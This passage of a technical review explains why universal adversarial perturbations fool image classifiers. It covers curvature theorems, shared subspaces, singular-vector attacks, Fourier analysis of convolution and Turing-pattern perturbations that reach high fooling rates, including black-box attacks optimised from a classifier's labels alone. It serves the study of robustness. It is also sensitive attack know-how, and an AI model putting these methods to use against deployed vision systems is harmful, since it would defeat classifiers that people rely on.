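The second theorem in the same paper assumes that the boundary has positive curvature, meaning that it bends towards the image, instead of being flat. Suppose the nearest boundary point is one unit to the right of the image and we move straight up. We would never reach a flat vertical boundary, but if the original label survives only inside a disk four units wide, from one unit right of the image to three units left, we leave the disk after √3, or about 1.73, units. The same is true if we move straight down. Positive curvature can therefore allow a direction to change the label, with either sign, even when it is perpendicular to the normal.

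The theorem needs a subspace of m dimensions in which most directions v have this property. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two competing logits at the nearest boundary point. Let α be the length of that difference's gradient there, divided by ‖r(x)‖. The condition is

uᵀHu / α ≥ κ‖u‖²

for every u in the plane that contains r(x) and v. It must hold with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of v, for almost all images. Then a single vector of length at most

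ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. This time the sign is fixed, so v is a true UAP.

With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives these lengths, again in units of the distance to the boundary:

| Curvature κ | Bound on length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 2.86 |
| 0.02 | 17.8 |

The value for κ = 1 shows how the formula behaves, but it can't occur under the theorem's assumptions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the condition as confining the boundary to a disk of radius 1/κ, but the inequality in their proof gives a disk of diameter 1/κ. The disk touches the nearest boundary point, which is at distance 1 from the image. If the disk were less than two units wide, its opposite side would be closer to the image than that point. The diameter 1/κ must therefore be at least 2, so κ can be at most 0.5.

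The last row shows that modest curvature is enough to give lengths like those in experiments. The paper gives no value of κ for an ImageNet network, so this doesn't test the theorem. The quadratic description also has to hold out to distance ρ, so a bound of 17.8 assumes that the boundary keeps its simple shape out to almost eighteen times the distance to its nearest point.

Increasing the number of shared dimensions, m, worsens the bound in the flat model and improves it in the curved model. In the flat model, a random vector has to align with the normals, and its component along each one tends to shrink as m grows. In the curved model, the first term of the bound accounts for the risk that a random v leans away from the boundary, and this risk shrinks as m grows.

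### The curvature subspace in practice

To find out whether real networks have such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They built the subspace in three steps:

1. For each of 100 training images, find the nearest point on the decision boundary.
2. Compute the Hessian there and keep only the part that acts along the boundary.
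3. Average the 100 matrices and keep the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of greatest average positive curvature.

On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was positively curved on average along random directions in this subspace, provided m was small. The researchers then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to one-fifth of the length random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The original UAP algorithm had a comparable fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

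Random vectors from a subspace of normals, built as in the CaffeNet test, changed the classifier's label for fewer images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude from this that curvature is the factor that governs robustness to universal perturbations. They contrast this with earlier explanations based on linearity or flat boundaries, including Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

The 85% figure somewhat favours curvature. If each image had a single flat boundary, random vectors would push about half the images away from it and could fool no more than 50% on average. This limit doesn't apply to curved boundaries, because v and −v can both cross them. But an image in a ten-class problem has nine rival classes, and flat boundaries on opposite sides of it would also let both v and −v fool the classifier. An experiment with only two classes would better separate these explanations.

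The evidence from ImageNet is weaker because it consists of pictures of selected cross-sections, whereas the LeNet test measured a fooling rate over a validation set. The researchers drew cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and a UAP. The boundary curved strongly towards the image there, but was nearly flat in cross-sections along random directions. They computed the UAP with the original algorithm, which has no term for curvature, so the method didn't impose the curvature.

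A shared subspace also explains why one network has many different UAPs. Pairs of perturbations drawn from LeNet's curvature subspace had normalised inner products below 0.1, as did pairs of the five GoogLeNet perturbations computed from reshuffled photographs. The shared subspace may also be why retraining a network against a few known UAPs leaves it vulnerable to new ones.

To test transfer, the researchers used principal angles to compare LeNet's subspace with that of Network in Network (NiN), another convolutional network. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first few angles were very small, so the two networks share some directions almost exactly. VGG-16's decision boundary also curved positively along a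 direction from CaffeNet's subspace in most of the cross-sections shown. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) adds that the subspaces of normals also align across networks.

Overlap can't explain everything about transfer, because the angles between two subspaces are the same whichever comes first, whereas transfer rates differ by direction.

### Class scores along the shared directions

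Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured how class scores change as images move along such directions. They adapted the curvature method to one class at a time. For "frog", they moved images of other classes to the boundary with "frog", averaged the Hessians there, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. They then added each eigenvector to test images in varying amounts and recorded the logits.

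The curves had nearly the same shape for most images. Adding a positively curved direction raised the frog score whatever the image showed. The network classified a deer with mild diamond-shaped striping as a frog. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the frog class, and flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range.

What differed between images was mainly the height of the curve. Jetley and colleagues write this as an approximate sum:

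F(image) ≈ G(s) + H(rest)

Here s is the amount of the pattern in the image, and "rest" is everything perpendicular to it. If a certain amount of striping raises the frog score of a deer image by 8, it also raises the frog score of a lorry image by about 8. This explains universality more directly than either theorem does. One perturbation works on many images because the network responds to the pattern in much the same way whatever else the image contains.

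The curves were also roughly symmetrical, so subtracting a pattern had much the same effect as adding it. The proposed reason is that contrast often reverses between natural images of the same class. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky share a label, so a useful feature detector should ignore the sign of the contrast. Networks trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST may be an exception, because the digits always have the same contrast with their background.

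This account also offers an explanation for dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each original class to the class GoogLeNet most often assigned to its perturbed images. The graph split into separate groups, and most arrows in each group pointed to one label. They suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. Jetley and colleagues instead attribute dominant labels to directions that each raise the score of a particular class. Both explanations could be true, since a class whose score rises easily along many directions would tend to occupy a large region.

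Jetley and colleagues then asked whether networks use the same directions to classify ordinary pictures. They projected each image onto a set of directions, which keeps only the part of the image along those directions, and measured accuracy on what remained. In many cases, a relatively small number of highly curved directions preserved most of the accuracy. Directions with little curvature contributed much less. Single-image perturbations and UAPs were concentrated in the same highly curved directions.

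In an experiment with AlexNet, such directions were removed by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network then fooled the modified system on only 41.65% of photographs, compared with 100% before. But this apparent gain in robustness was easy to undo. Making the perturbations ten times longer brought the rate back to 88.30%, and their length was still only about 1.5% of the photograph's.

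These results show that the network relies on the shared directions, so they are unlikely to be accidental gaps in what it has learned. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain them either, because accuracy along them was almost the same on training and test images.

Judging by eye, Jetley and colleagues found that the directions have visible low-level structure, such as stripes, but don't look like frogs or have any clear connection to the class they affect. A network can therefore use a pattern as evidence for a class even though a person would not guess the class from the pattern.

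### Curvature or slope

Many of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The resulting function is made of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero within each piece and undefined at the joins. Jetley and colleagues explain that the published curvature values come from finite differences, which compare gradients a short distance apart. These values measure bending across several pieces, in the same sense that a polygon with many straight sides bends like a circle when measured over several of them.

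Jetley and colleagues also reproduced the earlier accuracy trends without using second derivatives. They stacked DeepFool perturbations into a matrix, much as in the CaffeNet test, and projected images onto its leading singular vectors.

A small example shows why the two methods can agree. Suppose a pattern of strength s adds s² to a class score. The slope is 6 for an image with s = 3 and −6 for one with s = −3. The second derivative is 2 for both, so an average of Hessians picks out the pattern. A singular value decomposition of the slopes also picks it out because it ignores their sign. The average of the slopes would be zero, which may be one reason adding up single-image perturbations makes a poor UAP.

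In this example the direction matters because the score depends on it, and slope and curvature are two ways to detect that dependence. Accuracy after projection was about the same with positively and negatively curved directions, so positive curvature isn't special for classification.

These findings don't contradict the LeNet result, because Jetley and colleagues compared methods by how much accuracy the network kept after projection, while the LeNet experiment compared the fooling rates of random vectors. A subspace could contain everything the network needs for classification, yet random vectors drawn from it could still make poor UAPs, for instance if many of its directions fool the network with only one sign. Curvature may therefore help explain which shared directions make good UAPs, even if it isn't the reason the directions are shared.

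Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in a footnote that a classifier is generally easy to fool on an image close to the decision boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. In neural networks, strongly curved directions seem to correlate with directions open to attack, but this doesn't show that curvature causes the vulnerability.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, developed a theory that depends on slopes. They scale the gradient at each image to length 1 and compute the covariance matrix of these directions. If s is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, then the share of images with at least a fraction α of their gradient inside the top k directions is at least

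1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

for α below √s. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this is 87% of images. When the gradients are also strong and change slowly, a second result turns this alignment into a lower bound on the fooling rate. The bound depends on each image's margin, which is its score divided by the length of its gradient. The theory doesn't require the boundary to bend towards the image.

Dohmatob and colleagues criticize the earlier theorems for relying on curvature conditions at the closest boundary point of every input, which are hard to check in practice, and for requiring the subspace to align with the network's gradients across the data. The second criticism applies more to the flat theorem than to the curved one, which makes no assumption about the normals.

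Their own result covers only two-class problems, and its definition of fooling lets the attacker choose the sign and length of the step separately for each image, which a fixed UAP doesn't allow. The tests used two-layer ReLU networks on simulated data and a LeNet that distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s. In each case, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate rose quickly as the allowed length increased. A two-class problem naturally favours one dominant direction, so the result may not hold for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

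### Newer networks

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They studied a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, both trained on CIFAR-10. For the curvature measurements, they used a ResNet-50 with ELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU that gives the boundary well-defined second derivatives.

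Researchers took 100 test images and, for each one, searched for a series of perpendicular directions along which the decision boundary was as close as possible. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. A step of length 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network to zero along each of the first ten directions. A network trained with adversarial examples kept 65.4% accuracy along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. The boundary was also close between the directions found. Each image is therefore vulnerable throughout a sizeable subspace, which leaves more room for overlap between images than a single vulnerable direction would.

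But Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each image and did not test whether the subspaces overlap. Their results are evidence that newer networks have large subspaces of vulnerability, but they are not direct evidence about UAPs.

The curvature findings only partly fit the earlier account. Curvature was more extreme in the vulnerable subspaces than in random ones, and training on adversarial examples flattened the boundary. However, every boundary point had both positive and negative curvature, and in normally trained networks the mean curvature tended to be negative, even within the vulnerable subspaces.

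This is consistent with the LeNet measurement, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately selected the directions with the most positive average curvature, and a few strongly positive directions can exist alongside a negative mean. Positive curvature is also limited at the nearest boundary point, since too tight a bend would bring another part of the boundary closer to the image, while negative curvature has no such limit. However, the 2026 results rule out the idea that the boundary curves around each image in every vulnerable direction. Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier methods measured curvature inaccurately, so the LeNet values are worth checking with the newer formula.

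The evidence for subspaces shared across images and networks comes mainly from studies from 2017 and 2018 of older convolutional networks such as LeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-16. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes UAPs as more transferable across models and datasets than single-image perturbations, as we would expect if models shared these directions. However, *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent findings that UAPs designed for convolutional networks have limitations on vision transformers. Measuring the principal angles between the subspaces of a convolutional network and a transformer would show whether these limitations arise because the two share fewer directions.

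### From shared directions to visible patterns

The boundary measurements explain why UAPs exist much better than why they look like textures and shapes. Neither theorem in the 2017 analysis depends on which pixels are neighbours. In the thought experiment with rearranged pixels, the singular values of N, m, κ and the bounds on length therefore all stay the same, but the shared subspace fills with patterns that look like noise.

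A different result by Dohmatob and colleagues shows that geometry alone doesn't explain why a universal perturbation has a particular appearance. Suppose the images with a given label evenly fill a ball in d dimensions. Almost all the ball's volume is near its surface, and a step of length ε times the radius, in any fixed direction, moves at least a share 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of the images out of the ball. For d = 150,528 and a step of 1% of the radius, that is at least 85%, so plain noise would be an effective UAP for this classifier. But random vectors with about 4% of a photograph's length fool CaffeNet only 10% of the time. Real photographs and boundaries must therefore be arranged so that only certain directions work.

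The measurements narrow down the source of the structure. The directions that Jetley and colleagues extracted contained stripes and other low-level patterns, though their method has no step that favours patterns. The texture is therefore present in the network's response to images before anyone runs a UAP algorithm.

If all the shared directions are textures, that would also explain why repeated runs give UAPs that look alike but are nearly perpendicular. Adding waves from a limited range of frequencies can't create a frequency outside that range, so any mixture of fine stripes is still a fine texture. Recognisable shapes are harder to explain this way, because a random mixture of a hundred outlines would obscure each of them. For a bird or building to be visible, the optimisation would have to select particular directions and combine them in suitable proportions.

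Why the shared directions are textures remains unexplained. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) offers a starting point. It computes UAPs from the directions that a network's layers amplify most. When those layers are convolutions, these directions may tend to be waves.

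## Derivations from the structure of convolution

A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image. Because of this property alone, the patterns a convolution amplifies most are regular waves, which may be why the shared directions in convolutional networks look like textures. A row of eight pixels is enough to check the argument by hand.

### Why a convolution amplifies waves most

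The filter (1, 0, −1) subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from its left-hand one. Treat the row as a loop, so that the last pixel is next to the first, and define the energy gain as the sum of the squared outputs divided by the sum of the squared inputs. The row + + − − + + − −, where each sign stands for 1 or −1, gives

−2, 2, 2, −2, −2, 2, 2, −2.

The output is the same stripe, twice as strong and shifted one pixel along, so the energy rises from 8 to 32, a gain of 4. The row + − + − + − + − gives only zeros because each pixel's two neighbours are equal.

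Both results follow from one formula. If a wave advances by an angle w from each pixel to the next, the filter computes

cos(θ − w) − cos(θ + w) = 2 sin(w) sin(θ),

which is a wave of the same frequency with 2 sin(w) times the amplitude. The energy gain is therefore 4 sin²(w). The pattern + + − − advances by a quarter turn per pixel and gets the maximum of 4, while + − + − advances by half a turn and gets 0. White noise contains all frequencies equally, so its average gain is 2.

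Other filters behave the same way. A convolution adds up shifted copies of the image, each multiplied by a weight, and shifted copies of a wave add up to a wave of the same frequency, so no energy moves from one frequency to another. The gain for an image is therefore an average of the gains for its waves, weighted by each wave's energy. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so no image has a higher gain than a pure wave at the frequency with the highest gain.

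*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves the two-dimensional version for images that wrap around at the edges. With one input and one output channel, the layer's singular values are the magnitudes of the filter's Fourier transform, and their squares are the energy gains. With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix that describes how the channels combine. The most amplified input is then a wave in a particular mixture of colours.

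Unlike the theorems about decision boundaries, this argument depends on which pixels are neighbours, so it can help to explain visible structure.

### Stacked layers

Energy gains multiply when one convolution follows another. Three copies of the filter (1, 0, −1) in a row give:

| Input row | Gain, one filter | Gain, three filters |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + − − − − | 2 | 8 |
| + + − − + + − − | 4 | 64 |
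| + − + − + − + − | 0 | 0 |
| White noise, on average | 2 | 20 |

The best wave has twice the gain of noise after one filter and 3.2 times after three. After ten filters, the ratio would be about 5.7. Real layers have different filters, so the ratio grows like this only if successive layers amplify similar frequencies most.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) prove in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a stack of convolutions without activation functions is most sensitive to a single wave, however many layers it has. The proof also covers skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which at test time only rescales and shifts the outputs. If a layer moves its filter by s pixels at a time (a stride of s), the most amplified input is a combination of a few waves that match when sampled every s pixels. Average pooling is a special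 case of strided convolution. The proof does not cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, because it is not linear.

None of these results determines which wave is best, because that depends on the trained weights. For example, the filter (1, 1, 1) has its highest gain, 9, at frequency zero, so it responds most strongly to a uniform change in brightness. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) finds that the frequencies to which a vision model is sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

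Training may strengthen the tendency towards waves. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows that gradient descent on these networks favours solutions that use few frequencies. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports training experiments on filter width.

The wave result is exact only if the image wraps around at its edges. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier decomposition then fails. The mismatch between the waves and the real network begins at the borders, where Weng and colleagues saw the texture of their perturbations change.

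### The perturbation that most disturbs a hidden layer

Real networks have activation functions between their convolutions, so their response to a perturbation depends on the photograph. For a small perturbation v, however, the change in the output of layer i is approximately J(x)v, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix that records how each output of the layer changes with each pixel of the photograph x. Khrulkov and Oseledets used this approximation in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. They look for the single v that maximises

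Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q, with ‖v‖_p = 1,

where the sum runs over a small batch of photographs. The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. With p = q = 2, it is the ordinary leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. A per-pixel budget corresponds to p = ∞. The number q sets how changes in different units count: a large q gives most weight to the units that change most.

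For VGG-19's first pooling layer and 64 photographs, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets never build it. They use power iteration, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector:

1. Start with a random pattern v.
2. Multiply by J to find how v changes the layer for each photograph.
3. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1, keeping its sign. With q = 2, this does nothing.
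4. Multiply by the transpose of J, which carries the changes back to the pixels.
5. Rescale the result to the allowed size and repeat.

A single (1, 0, −1) filter shows why the method finds waves. With p = q = 2, each round multiplies the amplitude of every wave by its energy gain. The gain is 4 for the repeating pattern + + − − and 2 for a wave twice as long, so after ten rounds the first wave has grown by 1,024 times as large a factor as the second. The method strengthens whichever waves the layer amplifies most, even when it starts from noise.

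The best perturbations computed from 64 photographs, with q = 10 and a per-pixel budget of 10, fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test photographs, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. In a separate test, 16 photographs were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56%. The 2017 algorithm did better on both VGG networks when it used 10,000 photographs, but its fooling rate was only about 20% when Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it with 128.

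That so few photographs suffice is further evidence that different photographs share their most sensitive directions.

The perturbations also transferred well between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those two networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise harms all of them. The perturbations closely resemble published pictures of what activates an edge-detecting early layer of GoogLeNet. But both methods search for inputs that produce a strong response in a hidden layer, so the resemblance isn't independent confirmation.

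A larger disturbance doesn't always fool the network more often. In VGG-19, the perturbation for the second pooling layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled the network on 60% of photographs, while the one for the next convolution had a singular value of 1,275 and fooled it on only 33%. Layers differ in scale, so their singular values aren't directly comparable, but the example shows that the derivation is incomplete. It identifies what disturbs a layer most, but we must also assume that the disturbance will change the label, and this assumption holds better for some layers than others. Layers near the input generally gave the best results.

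Single-image attacks also find these directions. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that perturbations from iterative attacks align strongly with the leading singular vectors of the network's Jacobian. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) built targeted single-image perturbations from such singular vectors. Neither result is about UAPs, but the link between singular vectors and attacks is therefore not limited to one method of computing UAPs.

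### What the sign step does to the pattern

With a per-pixel budget, step 5 of the power iteration keeps only the sign of each value and sets every pixel to the limit, for the same reason as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. With q = 2, the update becomes

v ← sign(JᵀJv).

This changes the appearance of a wave considerably. A smooth wave with a period of eight pixels might have the values

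0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, −0.4, −0.9, −0.9, −0.4.

The sign step turns the wave into + + + + − − − −, a pair of flat patches with sharp edges. In a colour image, each of the three channels is at one of its two limits, so the pattern contains only eight colours. The hard edges and saturated colours of these perturbations therefore come partly from limiting the change to each channel value separately. A limit on the perturbation's total length would not require a sign step, so the wave would stay smooth.

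The sign step can also make a perturbation stronger. It flattens a long wave, which makes the component at the wave's original frequency about 27% stronger than a smooth wave with the same peak. Tsuzuku and Sato, who used single waves as universal perturbations, found that taking the sign raised the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 34.6% to 44.1% at a budget of 10. The rate rose by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points on three other networks, but at a budget of 20 it fell slightly on two of the four.

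### From power iteration to Turing patterns

In 1952 Alan Turing proposed that two chemicals which react and spread at different speeds can turn a uniform mixture into stable spots or stripes. Researchers have since used such reaction-diffusion models to describe the patterns on fish skin and leopard coats. In 1984 David Young reproduced the patterns with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Each cell computes a weighted sum of the values around it, with positive weights close by and negative weights in a surrounding ring, and switches on if the result is positive. The weights sum to zero over the whole neighbourhood.

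A one-dimensional version takes little arithmetic. Each cell is + or −. Add up the cell and its two nearest neighbours and multiply by 4. Then add up the four cells at distances two and three, multiply by 3, and subtract. The sign of the result is the cell's new value. On a loop of twelve cells, an irregular start settles in two steps:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | + − + + − + − − + − − + |
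| 1 | + + − + + − − + − − − + |
| 2 | + − − + + − − + + − − + |

The pattern + + − − reproduces itself under the rule, so further steps don't change it. The pattern + + + − − − also reproduces itself, and it has a larger gain. The automaton can therefore settle on different stripes depending on where it starts, and it doesn't always reach the ones with the largest gain.

Young's rule has the form "new pattern = sign(convolution of the old pattern)". Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues noticed how closely this resembles the update v ← sign(JᵀJv). In *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, they argue that JᵀJ, averaged over many photographs, is approximately a convolution too. The derivation has four steps:

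1. Suppose that each layer is a convolution M followed by ReLU. For a given photograph, ReLU passes some units and blocks the others. A diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros records which, so the Jacobian of layer i is D_i M_i … D_1 M_1.
2. For the first layer, JᵀJ is M₁ᵀD₁M₁, because squaring a matrix of ones and zeros on the diagonal leaves it unchanged. Only D₁ depends on the photograph.
3. Average over many photographs. If every unit is active on about the same fraction c of them, the average of D₁ is c times the identity matrix, and JᵀJ becomes c·M₁ᵀM₁. This is one convolution followed by its mirror image, which is again a convolution. ReLU has dropped out.
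4. For deeper layers, assume that activity in one layer is independent of activity in the others, and that the chance of two units in a layer being active together depends only on the distance and direction between them. Averaging then multiplies each entry of the matrix by a number that depends only on that displacement, so the matrix remains a convolution.

With the filter (1, 0, −1), the matrix M₁ᵀM₁ is a convolution with the weights (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1). These weights have a positive centre and negative surroundings and sum to zero, as in Young's automaton.

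But the derivation doesn't guarantee this shape. The filter (1, 1, 1) would give (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), a rule that favours large flat patches. The weights of M₁ᵀM₁ sum to zero only if the filter's weights do, and such a filter responds to contrast but not to overall brightness. Many filters in trained networks are like this because they have learned to detect edges. Convolution therefore explains why the update is an automaton, but the resemblance to Turing patterns also depends on what the network has learned.

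Swirls and spots also require weights that are the same in all directions, as Young's are. Waves of a given length then have equal gain whatever their orientation. A random starting image contains all of these waves, and none outgrows the others to take over the whole image. The image becomes a patchwork of orientations, with winding bands instead of straight stripes.

### Experiments with the automaton patterns

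Tursynbek and colleagues expected the patterns to become coarser in deeper layers, which involve more convolutions. They computed perturbations for each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19, and the typical feature size did grow with depth.

The growth in pattern size probably comes mainly from pooling, not from extra convolutions. In the table of stacked filters, the best wave is + + − − after one layer and after three, so depth alone doesn't lengthen it. But if a layer first averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, + + + + − − − − becomes + + − −, which the next (1, 0, −1) filter amplifies most. The original + + − − + + − − becomes + − + −, to which the filter gives no response. One pooling step therefore doubles the size of the stripe that is amplified most. This arithmetic isn't exact for VGG-19, which uses max-pooling, but each of its pooling layers also halves the resolution. An account based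 on both convolution and pooling fits the growth in pattern size better than the published derivation, which leaves pooling out.

Tursynbek and colleagues also changed the photographs in the batch and found little effect on the pattern or its fooling rate, even with blank white images, though they give no figures for this comparison. If the result holds, it is strong evidence that the texture comes from the network's weights, since a blank image has no texture. It is weaker evidence for the averaging argument. In a uniform image, a filter gives the same response everywhere except near the borders, so each filter's units are either all active or all blocked. This makes JᵀJ a convolution without averaging over photographs or assuming independence.

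The most direct test was to run the automaton without consulting a network. Patterns from a simple rule with random settings, at a per-pixel budget of 10, had these fooling rates on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with patterns whose settings the researchers had optimised:

| Pattern | MobileNetV2 | VGG-19 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simple rule | 52.8% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| Simple rule, optimised | 56.2% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
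| All weights optimised | 90.6% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| All weights optimised, colour channels mixed by summation | 94.8% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

The optimisation needed no access to the network's weights or gradients, only to its labels on 512 training photographs.

The first row is the most informative, because nothing in it was fitted to a network. In Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments, random noise with the same per-pixel limit fooled four ImageNet networks on 8% to 12% of photographs. Part of the difference between the automaton's patterns and this noise is due to length, since the automaton sets every pixel to its limit and noise drawn evenly from the allowed range is only about 58% as long. But noise with twice the limit is longer than the automaton's patterns, and it fooled the same networks on only 15% to 20% of photographs. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is approximate,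 but a gap this large suggests that texture itself is harmful to these classifiers.

The higher rates are weaker evidence for the theory, because once a search can choose every weight, the automaton is a compact way of describing textures, and the search picks whichever texture works best. The results are also more specific to one network. The pattern that fooled MobileNetV2 94.8% of the time fooled InceptionV3 only 35.0% of the time, which is below the rate for random automaton patterns.

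Two details of the optimised patterns agree with the Fourier argument. Colour mattered a great deal. The rate on MobileNetV2 was 61% when the three channels evolved separately and 95% when they were mixed, as we would expect if the network is most sensitive to a wave in a particular combination of colours. The starting state hardly mattered, so the pattern needs the right kind of texture but not an exact arrangement of it. With 500 queries, a search over the weights alone reached 94.5% on MobileNetV2 from random starts, while a search that also optimised the start reached 90.9%.

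Tursynbek and colleagues then removed all but the strongest frequencies from some of the optimised patterns. On VGG-19, the fooling rate changed by at most half a percentage point, so these patterns were essentially single waves. On InceptionV3, the fooling rate of one type of pattern fell by two to three points, and the pattern looked different afterwards. They also found that automaton patterns were more effective than the single-wave attack on all three networks, for example 81% against 53% on VGG-16.

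### How well the assumptions hold

The paper's appendix checks the assumptions on VGG-19. In the first six ReLU layers, the average share of active units ranges from 31% to 65%, and within each layer the standard deviation across units is 8% to 17% of the mean. The assumption that all units in a layer are about equally active is therefore reasonable for these layers.

To test independence, the researchers compared pairs of layers and counted how often corresponding units were in the same state, active or inactive. They took 50% agreement to mean no correlation. Agreement rose from 48% for the first and second layers through 52%, 55% and 56% to 61% for the seventh and eighth, so independence appears to weaken with depth.

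The 50% benchmark is right only if units are active half the time, because units that are mostly inactive will often agree by chance. From the published averages, full independence would give about 48%, 53% and 55% for the first three pairs, which almost exactly matches the observed figures. The paper doesn't list averages for the seventh and eighth layers, but if 31% and 22% of their units were active, independence would account for the last two figures too. The rise in agreement is therefore not clear evidence against the assumption.

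The test is also easy to pass, because filters are numbered arbitrarily and the fifth filter of one layer has no special relation to the fifth filter of the next. A unit is more likely to correlate with the units that feed into it, since their outputs determine whether it becomes active. Measuring those pairs would be much more informative.

Step 4 of the derivation also requires the statistics to be the same everywhere in the image. Centred objects and zero padding both make them less uniform. Tursynbek and colleagues estimate the border error at about 0.5%, based on the ratio of filter width to image width. For VGG-19's three-pixel filters this ratio is 1.3%, and the affected margin widens with each layer. The margin is still small in the early layers, where the perturbations work best.

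The derivation also leaves out skip connections, though this seems less serious than leaving out pooling. Tsuzuku and Sato cover skip connections for linear networks, and the automaton patterns worked best on MobileNetV2, which has them. Attention is harder to include because the weights it uses to combine different parts of the image depend on the image itself.

### Transformers and other newer networks

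The first step of a vision transformer is a convolution whose stride equals the width of the square patches into which it divides the image. Because the patches don't overlap, the most amplified input repeats the same small pattern in every patch, apart from differences in sign or strength. This structure doesn't favour a wave within each patch. The convolution argument, adjusted for the stride, therefore leads to a tiled pattern, which Benz and colleagues saw in the UAPs of these networks.

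Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, reran the singular-vector attack on newer networks, using 256 photographs and a per-pixel limit of 10. It fooled ResNet-101 on 50% of photographs and two vision transformers, DeiT and ViT, on 31% and 26%. A gradient-based attack using the same photographs fooled the three networks on only 17% to 19%. The singular-vector attack is therefore not limited to convolutional networks.

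They also developed a sparse version, which changes only 5% of the pixels but by any amount. On ViT, the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between the squares, so the design of the first layer is directly visible in the perturbation. The best layer to attack was the first one in the transformer's encoder, before much attention has taken place.

EfficientNet is a convolutional network, yet its sparse perturbations looked more like white noise than the other networks' did. They were also weak, with a fooling rate of 15% on the larger of the two versions tested. The search may have failed to find a good perturbation, or EfficientNet may not amplify any group of waves much more than the rest. Either way, convolution doesn't guarantee a visible pattern for every network and type of budget.

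The derivation explains the building-like UAPs for CLIP encoders less well. An automaton with one small set of weights makes repeating textures, but it cannot arrange windows and walls sensibly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the shapes come from the encoders' training images. Convolution can explain why a perturbation has a characteristic scale and repeats across the image, but shapes with distinct parts must have another source.

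### Shifted waves and nearly perpendicular perturbations

The wave argument may explain why repeated runs on GoogLeNet gave perturbations that look alike but are nearly perpendicular. Shifting the repeating row + + − − by one pixel, a quarter of its period, gives a row that is perpendicular to the original but has the same stripes. A convolution amplifies both rows equally because it applies the same weights at every position. The same is true of any wave and its quarter-period shift.

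One wave isn't enough to explain the observation. All shifted versions of a wave are mixtures of the same two perpendicular patterns, so five perturbations made from it could not all be nearly perpendicular to each other. Using many waves provides far more perpendicular patterns. If each run used the same 200 waves at equal strength but shifted each one at random, there would be 400 perpendicular patterns, as in the earlier example, and the typical cosine between perturbations would again be 0.05. The perturbations would all have the same power spectrum and look like samples of the same material.

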